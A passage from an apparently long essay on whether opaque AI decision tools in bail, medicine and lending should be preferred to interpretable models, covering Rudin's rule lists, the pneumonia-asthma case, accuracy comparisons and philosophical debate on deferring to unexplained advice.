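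Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the defendant's age tipped the advice, and a specialist replaces "young" in the assistant's activations. Assume that this changes the advice 70% of the time if age tipped it, as in the questions about unspoken steps, and 5% of the time if it didn't. If "detain" becomes "release", the probability that age tipped the advice rises to 93%, and the judge has good reason to think that following the advice would break her promise. If the advice stays the same, the probability falls only to 24%. The 70% comes from simple factual questions, and nobody has measured the rate for bail files.

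She could answer the same question by hand in a minute using Virginia's checklist, because the form shows how many points the defendant's age added.

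## How much predictive accuracy does transparency cost?

A printed form can show a judge how much a defendant's age counted. The usual reason for a county to buy something more complicated is accuracy. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* describes a frequent trade-off between how well a model performs and how well people can explain it, especially with neural networks. Afroogh and colleagues see the same pattern in the history of AI. Early systems built from logical rules were interpretable but limited, and many of their successors perform far better because their developers put effectiveness ahead of interpretability.

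In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with columns a person can understand, such as age, blood pressure or number of arrests. She argues that once analysts have prepared such data well, complex models often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. She also points out that a well-known graph of the trade-off, from an American defence research agency, was not based on data and had no units on its axes.

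Rudin argues that interpretability can even raise accuracy. Her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team could see what a model was doing, notice errors in the data, and correct them. The most accurate models they found were simple and used a few meaningful facts.

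### A rule list that matched COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from the Broward County data. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. The user reads down the list and stops at the first line that fits:

| Line | Defendant | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man aged 18 to 20 | Arrest |
| 2 | Aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
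| 3 | More than three prior offences | Arrest |
| 4 | Anyone else | No arrest |

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but it was about as accurate as the rule list on these data. Its long questionnaire also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry questionnaires will contain at least one error.

This comparison is weaker evidence about complicated models than it seems, because Rudin notes that COMPAS is not a machine-learning model and its secret formula is probably simple. The rule list therefore shows that secrecy and a long questionnaire added little accuracy in Broward County. Better evidence against complexity comes from other studies she cites, in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well across many definitions of it.

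The bail judge could use the list to answer the question that she could not answer with the opaque tool. The 19-year-old fits the first line, so the list predicts an arrest because he is a young man, regardless of his one earlier arrest. A 40-year-old with the same record would reach the last line and get the opposite prediction. The list still counts the 19-year-old's youth against him, but the judge would see within seconds that this conflicts with her promise.

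### Why an accurate interpretable model often exists

Rudin's general argument is about the "Rashomon set", all the models whose accuracy on a task is close to the best achievable. Records are finite and outcomes are partly unpredictable, so many different models may do about equally well. If a county tests a model on 1,000 past cases and it gets 70% right, its true accuracy could easily be three points higher or lower, and a one-point lead over another model may be luck. The larger and more varied the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model.

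Rudin suspects that such sets are often large, because very different methods tend to score similarly on the same data. The bail recommendation looked arbitrary because equally accurate models disagreed about one defendant. Rudin sees having many such models as an opportunity, since experts can choose one they understand, or add their own requirements, without losing accuracy. The county could look for a rule list that ignores age, for example, although the list might be less accurate if age is one of the best predictors.

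The argument is more convincing for tasks where models are less accurate. Two models that are each right 70% of the time can disagree about as many as 60% of cases, so a simple model could be as accurate as a complex one while making many different predictions. If both are right 99% of the time, they can disagree about at most 2% of cases, and the simple model would have to reproduce almost all of the complex model's predictions. Bail looks like the first kind of task, and recognising objects in photographs looks more like the second.

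An interpretable model can also exist without anyone finding it. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for each rule added to the list. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so the algorithm uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute, but Rudin concedes that such problems are generally hard to compute and that many organisations have no analysts trained to solve them.

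### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

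The project had also trained a rule-learning system on the same records. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the rule described the records correctly, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

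The prediction was dangerous because hospitals would use it to decide whom to admit. Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die but only 5% of those with asthma do, because they get intensive care, and 20% of those with asthma would die if sent home. (These figures are invented.) A model trained on the records would give a patient with asthma a 5% risk, which assumes he gets intensive care. A hospital that admits only high-risk patients would then send him home, where his risk is 20%.

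The usual testing, on new records from the same hospitals, would not have exposed the mistake, because patients with asthma would again have died less often and the model would have looked accurate. The researchers found it only because one of their models was readable.

The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had thought to look for. They recommended logistic regression instead because they thought transparency was worth losing nine points of AUC.

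By 2015 the price had largely disappeared. Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalized additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each fact about a patient and adds them up:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f can be a curve of almost any shape, so risk might stay flat until age 50 and then climb. A doctor can look at the curves one at a time. The version they used also included terms for some pairs of facts, which are necessary when one fact changes the effect of another. For example, youth might add more to a bail score for defendants with an earlier arrest.

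*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) describes the pneumonia data as 14,199 records with 46 facts about each patient and a death rate of 10.86%. The additive model's AUC on these data was about 0.86, slightly higher than that of a random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees. The additive model had learned the asthma rule too, and it gave lower risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for similar reasons. But doctors could see these terms in the additive model and remove or redraw them.

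Without the asthma term, the model would have scored asthma patients as if they did not have asthma, even though their untreated risk was higher. Nobody could tell from the records how much higher, because so few of these patients had gone without intensive care. Someone with medical knowledge would still have had to decide how to handle them. The doctors could spot the rule only because they already knew it was wrong. They might have mistaken an equally dangerous pattern in something less familiar, such as a blood test, for a discovery.

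### Comparisons on tables of data

The pneumonia model is one success, and researchers may be more likely to publish successes. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured the accuracy gap on two public-policy tasks. One model predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year of school, so the school could give them extra tutoring. The other predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so tax assessors would know which to inspect. For both tasks, the researchers assumed that staff could handle only a quarter of the list, so they also measured how many of the top-scoring quarter the model had classified correctly.

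| Task | What the score measures | Best opaque model | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | All predictions | 89% | 88% |
| Students | Top-scoring quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses | All predictions | 89% | 88% |
| Houses | Top-scoring quarter | 85% | 78% |

The opaque model led by about a point or not at all on three of the four measures, and by seven points on the fourth. Inspecting a quarter of about 21,600 houses means 5,400 visits, so a seven-point lead sends inspectors to the right house roughly 380 more times. An assessor's office that had compared only overall accuracy would have missed this difference. A buyer should therefore measure the gap on the cases where staff will use the model.

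Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the interpretable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each saw one opaque and one interpretable model and tried to predict a model's output and name the fact that most affected it. Participants did not perform significantly differently with the two kinds of model on either task, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many of those shown a decision tree chose the fact at the top, whether or not it was the most important.

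These participants spent about ten minutes on the survey, and some mistakenly thought the second task was about one student or house instead of the whole model. They also received a summary of which facts mattered overall, even for the opaque models. A judge who uses the same form every week would presumably learn to read it. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a model is transparent to its users because experts classify it as interpretable.

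Larger comparisons of accuracy mostly support Rudin on tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early one, in which the statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 data sets, in 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. High accuracy therefore does not always require an opaque model, though opaque models may still be more accurate on some data sets.

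The newest studies support the same conclusion, with some qualifications. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an additive model called the explainable boosting machine ranked higher on average than XGBoost, a popular opaque model built from many small decision trees. The comparison used a collection of regression tasks, in which the model predicts a quantity instead of a yes or no. But interpretable models as a group still trailed the opaque ones, and average ranks don't show how large the differences in accuracy were.

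*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 real data sets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, tended to do best. On yes-or-no tasks, which include most questions about bail or diagnosis, no stable ranking emerged, and the characteristics of a data set did not help predict which method would do best. A hospital that gets a poor result from one interpretable method therefore hasn't shown that interpretability reduces accuracy, because a different interpretable method might have done better. The "interpretability tax" that the paper reports for some methods refers to longer training times, not lost accuracy.

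Some of the models that do well in these comparisons are hard to read in practice. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that additive models with pair terms often learn contour plots too jagged to check against what experts know. He replaces each plot with a single smooth hill, which can be steeper on one side than the other. On six benchmarks, the simplified model was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs and came close to those with pairs. Its accuracy also depended on the number of hills, and a reader has to inspect every one. So there seems to be a trade-off between accuracy and readability among interpretable models, even where the best of them match opaque ones.

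Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as opaque ones on those data. FICO had not asked for interpretable models because it did not expect anyone could build one for the task.

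### Images, language and open-ended advice

The case against opaque models is much weaker when the data are not tabular. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing, so a rule list about pixels would be inaccurate and unreadable. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise describes deep neural networks as generally the best performers where data are plentiful, and notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many facts in combination. Reading a scan or a paragraph depends on such combinations to an extreme degree.

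Rudin hopes to build some interpretability into image models. She describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow by adding up how closely the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. These comparisons are the model's actual calculation, while a heat map added afterwards may not reflect that calculation faithfully. Such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from. However, a doctor using one on lung scans would see which patches it had compared but, as with a heat map, would not see what made them similar.

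Opaque models' accuracy on images can also be overstated. Rudin cites a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to use the word "portable", printed on some X-rays to show which machine took them, perhaps because sicker patients were more likely to be X-rayed in bed. Such a clue can improve accuracy at the hospital that supplied the data but reduce it at one with different equipment, so part of the network's apparent advantage over a simpler model may disappear when the first hospital replaces its scanner.

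Other researchers are trying to make neural networks easier to read by making them sparse, so that only a few parts are used in each calculation. *XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of a network for tabular data into nameable features, then bases its predictions on those features. It beat conventional interpretable models on nearly every data set tested and roughly matched opaque ones, though it was slightly behind XGBoost on one data set. This helps with tabular data, where interpretable models were already competitive.

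Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which most of the connections were zero. They could trace the few parts that handled a simple job, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text in computer code. The parts needed for such jobs were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. But the researchers say it remains difficult to make these models much larger while keeping them readable. The jobs they traced are also much simpler than advising a judge on a bail case.

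No interpretable model can currently read a police report and discuss what to do about the defendant. A county that wants this kind of advice has to accept opacity or divide the work between a language model and an interpretable one. In Rudin's electrical-grid project, part of the data was free text written by repair crews, and the final models still used a small number of meaningful facts. Similarly, a language model could extract facts from the police report, such as a move to another town, and a published checklist could turn them into a score. The extraction would still be opaque, but the judge could check each fact against the file. She would lose anything the language model could have noticed that the checklist doesn't cover.

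### Errors by the model and errors in the decision

When a person makes the final choice, the more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems to handle 1,000 cases. The opaque one is wrong in 80 cases, and reviewers catch 5% of those errors, which leaves 76 wrong decisions. The interpretable one is wrong in 100 cases, but reviewers can see how it reached its answers and catch 30% of the errors, which leaves 70.

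That calculation leaves out the correct advice that reviewers overturn. Reviewers who can see how a model works have more to object to, and some of their objections will be mistaken. The table shows two possibilities for the interpretable model.

| | Opaque model | Interpretable model, careful reviewers | Interpretable model, overconfident reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 80 | 100 | 100 |
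| Wrong advice caught | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong advice followed | 76 | 70 | 70 |
| Right advice wrongly overturned | 5 | 9 | 18 |
| Total wrong decisions | 81 | 79 | 88 |

The interpretable model loses its advantage once reviewers wrongly overturn more than 11 of its 900 correct recommendations, or about 1.2%. If reviewers wrongly overturned the same number of recommendations from each system, they would have to catch more than 24% of the interpretable model's errors for it to end up with fewer errors than the opaque model. If the interpretable model made 110 errors instead of 100 and reviewers caught 30% of them, 77 would remain, one more than with the opaque model, before counting wrong reversals.

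These rates are invented, and 30% is probably optimistic for reviewers who see one case at a time. Experiments have seldom found that explanations help people reject wrong advice, and Bell's participants understood interpretable models no better than opaque ones. If reviewers catch 5% of the errors with either system, the more accurate model is clearly better, and a hospital that chose the transparent one has given up accuracy without benefiting from the transparency.

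Transparency may be more valuable before anyone uses the model. In the pneumonia project, a few experts read the asthma rule once and could have prevented its error for every later patient, without anyone having to catch it case by case. If one bad rule caused 40 of the interpretable model's 100 errors, fixing it would leave 60, fewer than the opaque model makes, even without reviewers. A hospital choosing between the two should ask how accurate each model is, who will read it, and when.

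### When simple models are unfair

Simplicity can also harm the people transparency is meant to protect. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2019) studies models that are simple because they give the same score to people who differ in relevant ways. The first line of Rudin's rule list does this by treating all men aged 18 to 20 alike, whatever their records.

Suppose that 60 of 100 young men have no record and a 40% chance of arrest, while the other 40 have a record and an 80% chance. Their average risk is 56%, so a rule that uses only age predicts arrest for all of them and is right about 56. A rule that also uses their records would predict arrest for the 40 with a record and no arrest for the other 60, and would be right about 68 (32 of the first group and 36 of the second). Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, some more complex model can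 always improve on a simple one in both accuracy and fairness to a disadvantaged group.

Their other result is that leaving information out of a model can create a reason to discriminate. Suppose half of the 100 men live in a rich district, where 80% have no record, and half in a poor one, where 40% have none. Among men with the same record, the district makes no difference to the risk, so a model that uses records gains nothing from knowing where they live. But a model that ignores records would predict better if it used the address, because the average risk is 48% in the rich district and 64% in the poor one. It would then treat a man from the poor district with no record as a danger because of his neighbours' records.

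This is a strong argument against very short rule lists, but it doesn't show that opaque models are fair. The proof compares a simple model with one that uses the true risks. A real complex model has to estimate those risks and may predict the wrong thing, like the health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. An additive model that keeps every relevant fact also lumps people together much less than a four-line list does. A fully transparent form can still be too crude for the bail judge to keep her promise, because it doesn't separate the dangerous 19-year-olds from the others.

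### What the public prefers

People affected by AI decisions have an interest in both accuracy and interpretability. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants wanted AI systems to be interpretable across a wide range of uses, especially when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they prioritized accuracy, including under those conditions.

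This is understandable, because a patient waiting for a scarce organ would like to know why the system ranked someone else higher but has more to lose from a wrong ranking. The finding weakens any claim that the public would always choose an interpretable model for the most serious decisions.

The survey answers apply only where people must trade accuracy for transparency. On many tabular datasets, a good interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one or about a point less accurate, so people can have both. The survey question also doesn't specify what the accuracy figure measures. A participant who preferred the more accurate pneumonia model would presumably have changed her mind on learning that its accuracy was measured on intensive care patients and that the hospital planned to use it to send people with asthma home.

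## Should a decision-maker ever break a commitment on advice nobody can explain?

Suppose outside testers have checked the county bail tool's predictions for teenagers, and no interpretable model does as well. If the tool still recommends detaining the 19-year-old for reasons nobody can trace, could that ever be enough for the judge to break her promise?

Philosophers have given four main answers. Some hold that an adviser's proven record is enough to justify breaking the commitment. Others reply that a judge owes the defendant reasons, that nobody should settle a moral question by deferring to an adviser, or that people make commitments to avoid recalculating in every case.

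### When a good record is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, although its mechanism remains uncertain. Both drugs helped patients, and few people would say doctors should have waited to learn how they worked. Defenders of opaque AI argue that people can likewise rely on software that has passed careful tests, even if nobody can explain its advice.

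They add that explanations can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. The surgeons could explain the operation, but it left their patients worse off. On this view, a hospital that rejects the more accurate system because it is opaque puts patients at risk for the sake of an explanation that may be wrong.

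*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that opacity is less of an obstacle to justified belief than many scholars think. Under its theory, computational reliabilism, a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if she has good evidence that the algorithm is reliable. That evidence can include tests of the software and its history of successes and failures, so she doesn't need to understand the algorithm's inner workings.

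The best reply is that a system is reliable only at particular tasks. A trial can show that a painkiller works, but not that relief is worth the risk of a stomach bleed to a particular patient. Similarly, tests can show that a bail tool's 35% risk scores are accurate, but not that defendants with that score should be jailed. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and a court that followed the same approach would use its tool only for the prediction that testers had validated.

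Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief doesn't by itself justify an action. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including that a doctor may be justified in believing something without being justified in acting on it.

In the bail case, a good record lets the judge believe the 35% figure. Her promise depends on whether the danger is clear, and an unexplained score could sometimes show that too. Suppose 19-year-olds charged with assault score 33% on average. A score of 35% then adds almost nothing to what she knows from this defendant's age and charge. If he scored 85%, something in his file would have to set him apart from other 19-year-olds. If the tool also had a good record with teenagers who score that high, she would have evidence of a clear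 danger without knowing what set him apart. Reliability could therefore justify detaining him at 85% without breaking her promise, but it gives her no reason to break the promise at 35%.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker for bail because a defendant can't refuse the county's tool, while a patient can usually refuse a drug that nobody understands.

### Whether the defendant has a right to reasons

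The philosophers Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023) that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about. Roughly, a judge has to base her decision on the facts that matter and be in a position to tell that she is doing so. If she jails the 19-year-old because of the single word "detain", she can't tell whether she is jailing him for his record or his age. She may have reached the right outcome and still have failed to give him due consideration. The loan officers in Chan's experiment who declined to open an explanation would have failed in the same way.

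A rival view is that the judge owes the defendant a justification, and transparency matters much less. Knowing how a system reached a result doesn't establish whether the result is right. Suppose the judge rereads the file and finds that, on the morning after his arrest, the defendant sent threatening messages to the man he had fought. The tool had no access to the messages and may have recommended detention because he is young. She can still give him a good reason for jailing him, and he can dispute it. A complete account of the tool's calculation might not give him a good reason. If he learned that his age added 15 points, he would know where his score came from but not why it justified jailing him.

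This seems correct, and the judge would also have kept her promise. But she would no longer be following the recommendation, which only prompted her to look again. The messages would have justified detention even without the tool.

Problems arise when a decision-maker starts with the verdict and looks for reasons to support it, because almost every file contains something that counts against the defendant. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* is more optimistic, arguing that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI. That may well be true when the clinician can check the explanation against the patient. The judge can apply a stricter check by asking whether she would have jailed a young defendant for the reason she found before she saw the word "detain".

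In *'Let Me Explain'*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied what can happen when people have to justify decisions they did not make. For one of their field studies, Mayer observed and interviewed loan consultants at a large German bank. From 2017, software approved or rejected the loans. The consultants entered the customer's details, clicked "make a decision" and passed on the result. After a rejection, the software gave them a page of bullet points that they often couldn't understand. One consultant described an applicant with an above-average income and no debts who was rejected for an "unstable financial situation".

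Consultants kept the page from customers, for example by not turning the screen towards them, and gave reasons of their own. One said it was convenient to blame a new income threshold on inflation, and asked, "How should the customer know?" In a meeting Mayer observed, a consultant blamed a problematic credit history. When the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about.

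A customer who is given an invented reason for a refusal may spend months trying to correct a credit record that had nothing to do with the decision. He would be better off hearing that the computer refused him and nobody knows why.

Opacity was only part of the cause. The consultants also feared that customers would stop needing them if they admitted how little they now decided. The behaviour was not inevitable. At a biotechnology company in the same study, employees who had to present an AI system's choice of seeds began with vague remarks about seed colour but later showed the software's outputs. They worked continuously with the same managers, who asked questions. Bank customers usually met a consultant once and could try another bank. A defendant with a persistent lawyer is closer to the seed managers, although a short hearing leaves little time for questions.

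Some philosophers object that all this holds AI to a higher standard than people. A judge can't inspect her own brain, and her account of why she believed one witness over another may also be constructed afterwards. Ross (2022) describes the dispute in *AI and the expert*. Zerilli and colleagues argue that many proposed rules demand more transparency from AI than from people, and more than is necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that there may be a double standard but think it is appropriate.

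Ross thinks both sides compare AI with ordinary people when they should compare it with specialists. We expect ordinary people to give reasons that most others can follow. We don't expect this of specialists, because a patient would need something like a medical degree to follow her doctor's reasoning completely, but she acts reasonably and ethically when she relies on the doctor. Ross argues that people mostly want transparency as a sign that a system is trustworthy, so using an opaque system may be acceptable if they can establish trust in some other way.

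The comparison fits some medical uses of AI better than it fits bail. Other doctors can follow a doctor's reasoning, but Ross acknowledges that perhaps nobody understands how each fact affected a very complex model's output. The patient relies on an expert for her own treatment, while the judge would be relying on the tool to jail somebody else. A biased tool also affects defendants throughout the county, not only those who come before one biased judge.

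Anyone who demands that an AI system be completely transparent can fairly be accused of a double standard. The accusation is weaker against a demand that the judge give the defendant the reason she actually relied on, because she owed defendants that before the county had any software.

### Deferring on a moral question

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills argues that even if the friend is right, Eleanor lacks something important, which is an understanding of why eating meat is wrong. Without it, she can't explain why it's wrong or work out what that implies about wearing leather. If she stops eating meat, she does the right thing without acting on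 the reasons that make it right.

In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asks why deferring to someone else on a moral question seems so odd when relying on a weather forecaster does not. If moral questions have right answers, some people should be better at finding them, and relying on those people should be equally sensible. McGrath has also argued that moral experts are hard to identify because there is no independent check on their record. We can check a forecast by seeing whether it rained, but we have no similar way to check a judgment about how bad a wrongful detention is.

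Other philosophers defend moral deference. Paulina Sliwa points out that people often ask for moral advice, and that this is sensible when anger or self-interest might distort their judgement. David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that if another person is more likely to judge correctly, someone who insists on working out the answer alone exposes others to a greater risk of being wronged. In his view, it would be self-indulgent to make them bear that risk for the sake of one's own moral understanding.

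In the bail case, the judge can accept the 35% prediction as she would a weather forecast. The recommendation to detain also reflects the officials' view that a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention. If she adopted that ratio only because the tool uses it, she would be deferring on a moral question. Enoch's argument would support her only if she had reason to believe that the officials weigh the two mistakes better than she does. On McGrath's view, a log of correct predictions, however long, can't give her that reason.

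She might follow the officials for another reason, for example because voters elected them to set bail policy. She would then be respecting their authority, which doesn't require her to think they have better moral judgement. She could also ask a language-model assistant to argue for the four-to-one ratio. Unlike a bare recommendation, an argument would give her reasons she could try to understand. If she understood them and they persuaded her, she would have learned something, and Hills would not object.

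Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that people lose something when AI makes decisions such as whether to imprison them for life or refuse to pay for a life-saving treatment, even if human experts would agree with every decision. The person affected deserves to have the decision made and communicated by someone who appreciates what it means for their life. Judges and doctors owe people this because of their roles. When they hand the decision to AI, they deny that person a form of respect and weaken their own capacity to take responsibility.

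A defendant might answer that he would rather have a machine correctly release him than a judge mistakenly jail him. Susienka defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to determine which ones. She doesn't claim that dignity always outweighs accuracy. Her objection is also to outsourcing the decision, so a judge who hears the defendant and makes up her own mind, with the score as one piece of evidence, could still take responsibility for it. Susienka warns that it is hard to keep a score in that role, since nobody intended COMPAS to be used alone, yet it often has been.

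### Why commitments should be hard to break

People make some commitments because they expect to be tempted to act differently later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains one reason for this, using the example of a government that doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain. The government announces that it will not pay for flood defences there, but once people have built houses, its best option is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build. The government makes the best decision at every stage and ends up with the result it wanted to avoid. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the plan that is best in advance is no longer best when it has to be carried out.

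A court can face the same problem. Suppose a judge announces that young people who have missed a court date will not go to jail for it if they come in within a week. When one of them arrives, jailing him would guarantee that he attends his next hearing, and it seems to do little harm because he has already come in. But others will hear about it and stay away. A tool that assessed each arrival separately could recommend jail every time without making an error about any of the people it assessed.

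In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen argues that a rational person can be resolute. A resolute chooser adopts the best overall plan and then carries it out, even when a different action would look better in isolation. A chooser who re-evaluates everything at each step can't benefit from such plans, because she knows she will abandon them.

The judge's promise about defendants under 21 is less clearly of this kind, because it isn't mainly meant to change how they behave. But keeping it every time could still produce better results than judging each exception separately. Suppose the tool recommends jailing 100 young defendants whom she has promised to release. An exception would be right in 20 of these cases, doing 3 units of good in each, and wrong in the other 80, doing 1 unit of harm in each.

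| The judge's policy | Good done | Harm done | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make every exception the tool recommends | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| Make 15 of the right exceptions and 10 of the wrong ones | 45 | 10 | +35 |

These figures are invented, but they show why opacity matters. Exceptions are worth making if she can tell the good ones from the bad, and an unexplained recommendation doesn't help her do that. Even without an explanation, though, if more than 25 of the 100 exceptions were right, she would do better by following every recommendation than by always keeping her promise.

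The classic objection is that it is "rule worship" to keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made this charge famous in the 1950s. If the judge knew that detaining this defendant would be better for everyone, it would be strange to release him out of loyalty to something she once said in public. McClennen can answer that the judge's reason is the value of the whole plan, but this answer holds only while the plan is still a good one.

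What has changed since she made her promise therefore matters. She already knew that some young defendants would look risky and meant the promise to cover them, so a 35% score gives her no new reason to reconsider. But if she learned that her leniency was sending more young people to prison, which she had meant to prevent, refusing to reconsider would be rule worship.

### When neither following nor overriding is right

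All four answers assume that the decision-maker must choose between the recommendation and the commitment. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, argue that this is often a false choice. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system that performs about as well as doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, Parker, would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. Clinical guidelines don't settle the matter.

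Pozzi and colleagues find fault with three standard responses. One is for Parker to defer to the system, but its recommendation doesn't account for the patient's bad experience with blood thinners and fear of bleeding. They borrow a definition of an epistemic authority as a source that gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence. A good record on past patients doesn't make software such an authority when the doctor has learned something important from the current patient.

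She could also overrule the system. Many laws and guidelines require that doctors be able to do this, but they rarely specify when doctors should. Overruling a computer can be a mistake. In 2015, a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system.

Kempt and Nagel propose requiring a doctor who disagrees with an AI diagnosis to get a second opinion from another doctor. Pozzi and colleagues reply that this takes time, which a patient with a clot may not have, and that the second doctor might recommend a third treatment. The rule also requires no check when the doctor and the system agree, although both can be wrong.

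What Parker should do depends on why she and the system disagree. Their recommendations may rest on different evidence, different weightings of the same evidence, or different goals for the patient. Even a shared principle of avoiding risk can lead to different recommendations, since the system's guards against the clot and hers against a bleed. She might end up prescribing a short course of blood thinners, which neither had suggested. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement, and that a disagreement can be useful because it reveals uncertainty that would otherwise go unnoticed.

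ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. This supports questioning advice, but it is not evidence for keeping commitments, because an officer can question a recommendation and then agree with it.

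The bail judge has intermediate options too. She could order the 19-year-old to stay away from the man he fought, or have someone supervise him until the trial. Either would reduce the danger without jailing him, so she would keep her promise. But a compromise isn't always safer. For example, half a treatment can expose a patient to side effects without curing the disease.

Rejecting any standard protocol is also in tension with the case for resolute choice. Parker has no prior commitment in the example, so she loses nothing by considering everything afresh. But a judge who has promised to treat young defendants a certain way, and who fears criticism if she releases one against the tool's advice, may need a rule for the moments when fresh consideration would lead her to the wrong decision.

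### Three sorts of commitment

How much an unexplained recommendation should count depends on the basis for the commitment. The table applies each of the four answers to three types of commitment.

| | Rests on a factual belief | Sets priorities | Rules out an act, or is a promise to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proven record is enough | Can overturn it, if the tests covered that belief | Can't settle it | Can provide facts to the people who hold the promise |
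| The decision subject deserves reasons | The test results can serve as the reason | Needs an argument that the person can dispute | Needs a reason that those relying on it can assess |
| Moral questions need one's own judgement | No objection | Forbids borrowing the adviser's priorities | Forbids letting the adviser declare an exception |
| Commitments prevent recalculation | Reconsider if the belief proves false | Keep it in the cases it anticipated | Keep it, and change it openly for the future |

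The case for breaking a commitment is strongest when the commitment rests on a factual belief. Suppose a hospital gives patients over 75 half the usual dose of a drug because its doctors believe the full dose harms them. An opaque system recommends full doses for some of these patients, and in a large randomised trial fewer of them die when doctors follow it. The hospital should change its policy even if nobody can explain how the system picks them. The doctors can still give a patient a good reason for the full dose, which is that people like him did better in the trial. The change also serves the old policy's purpose, which was to protect older patients.

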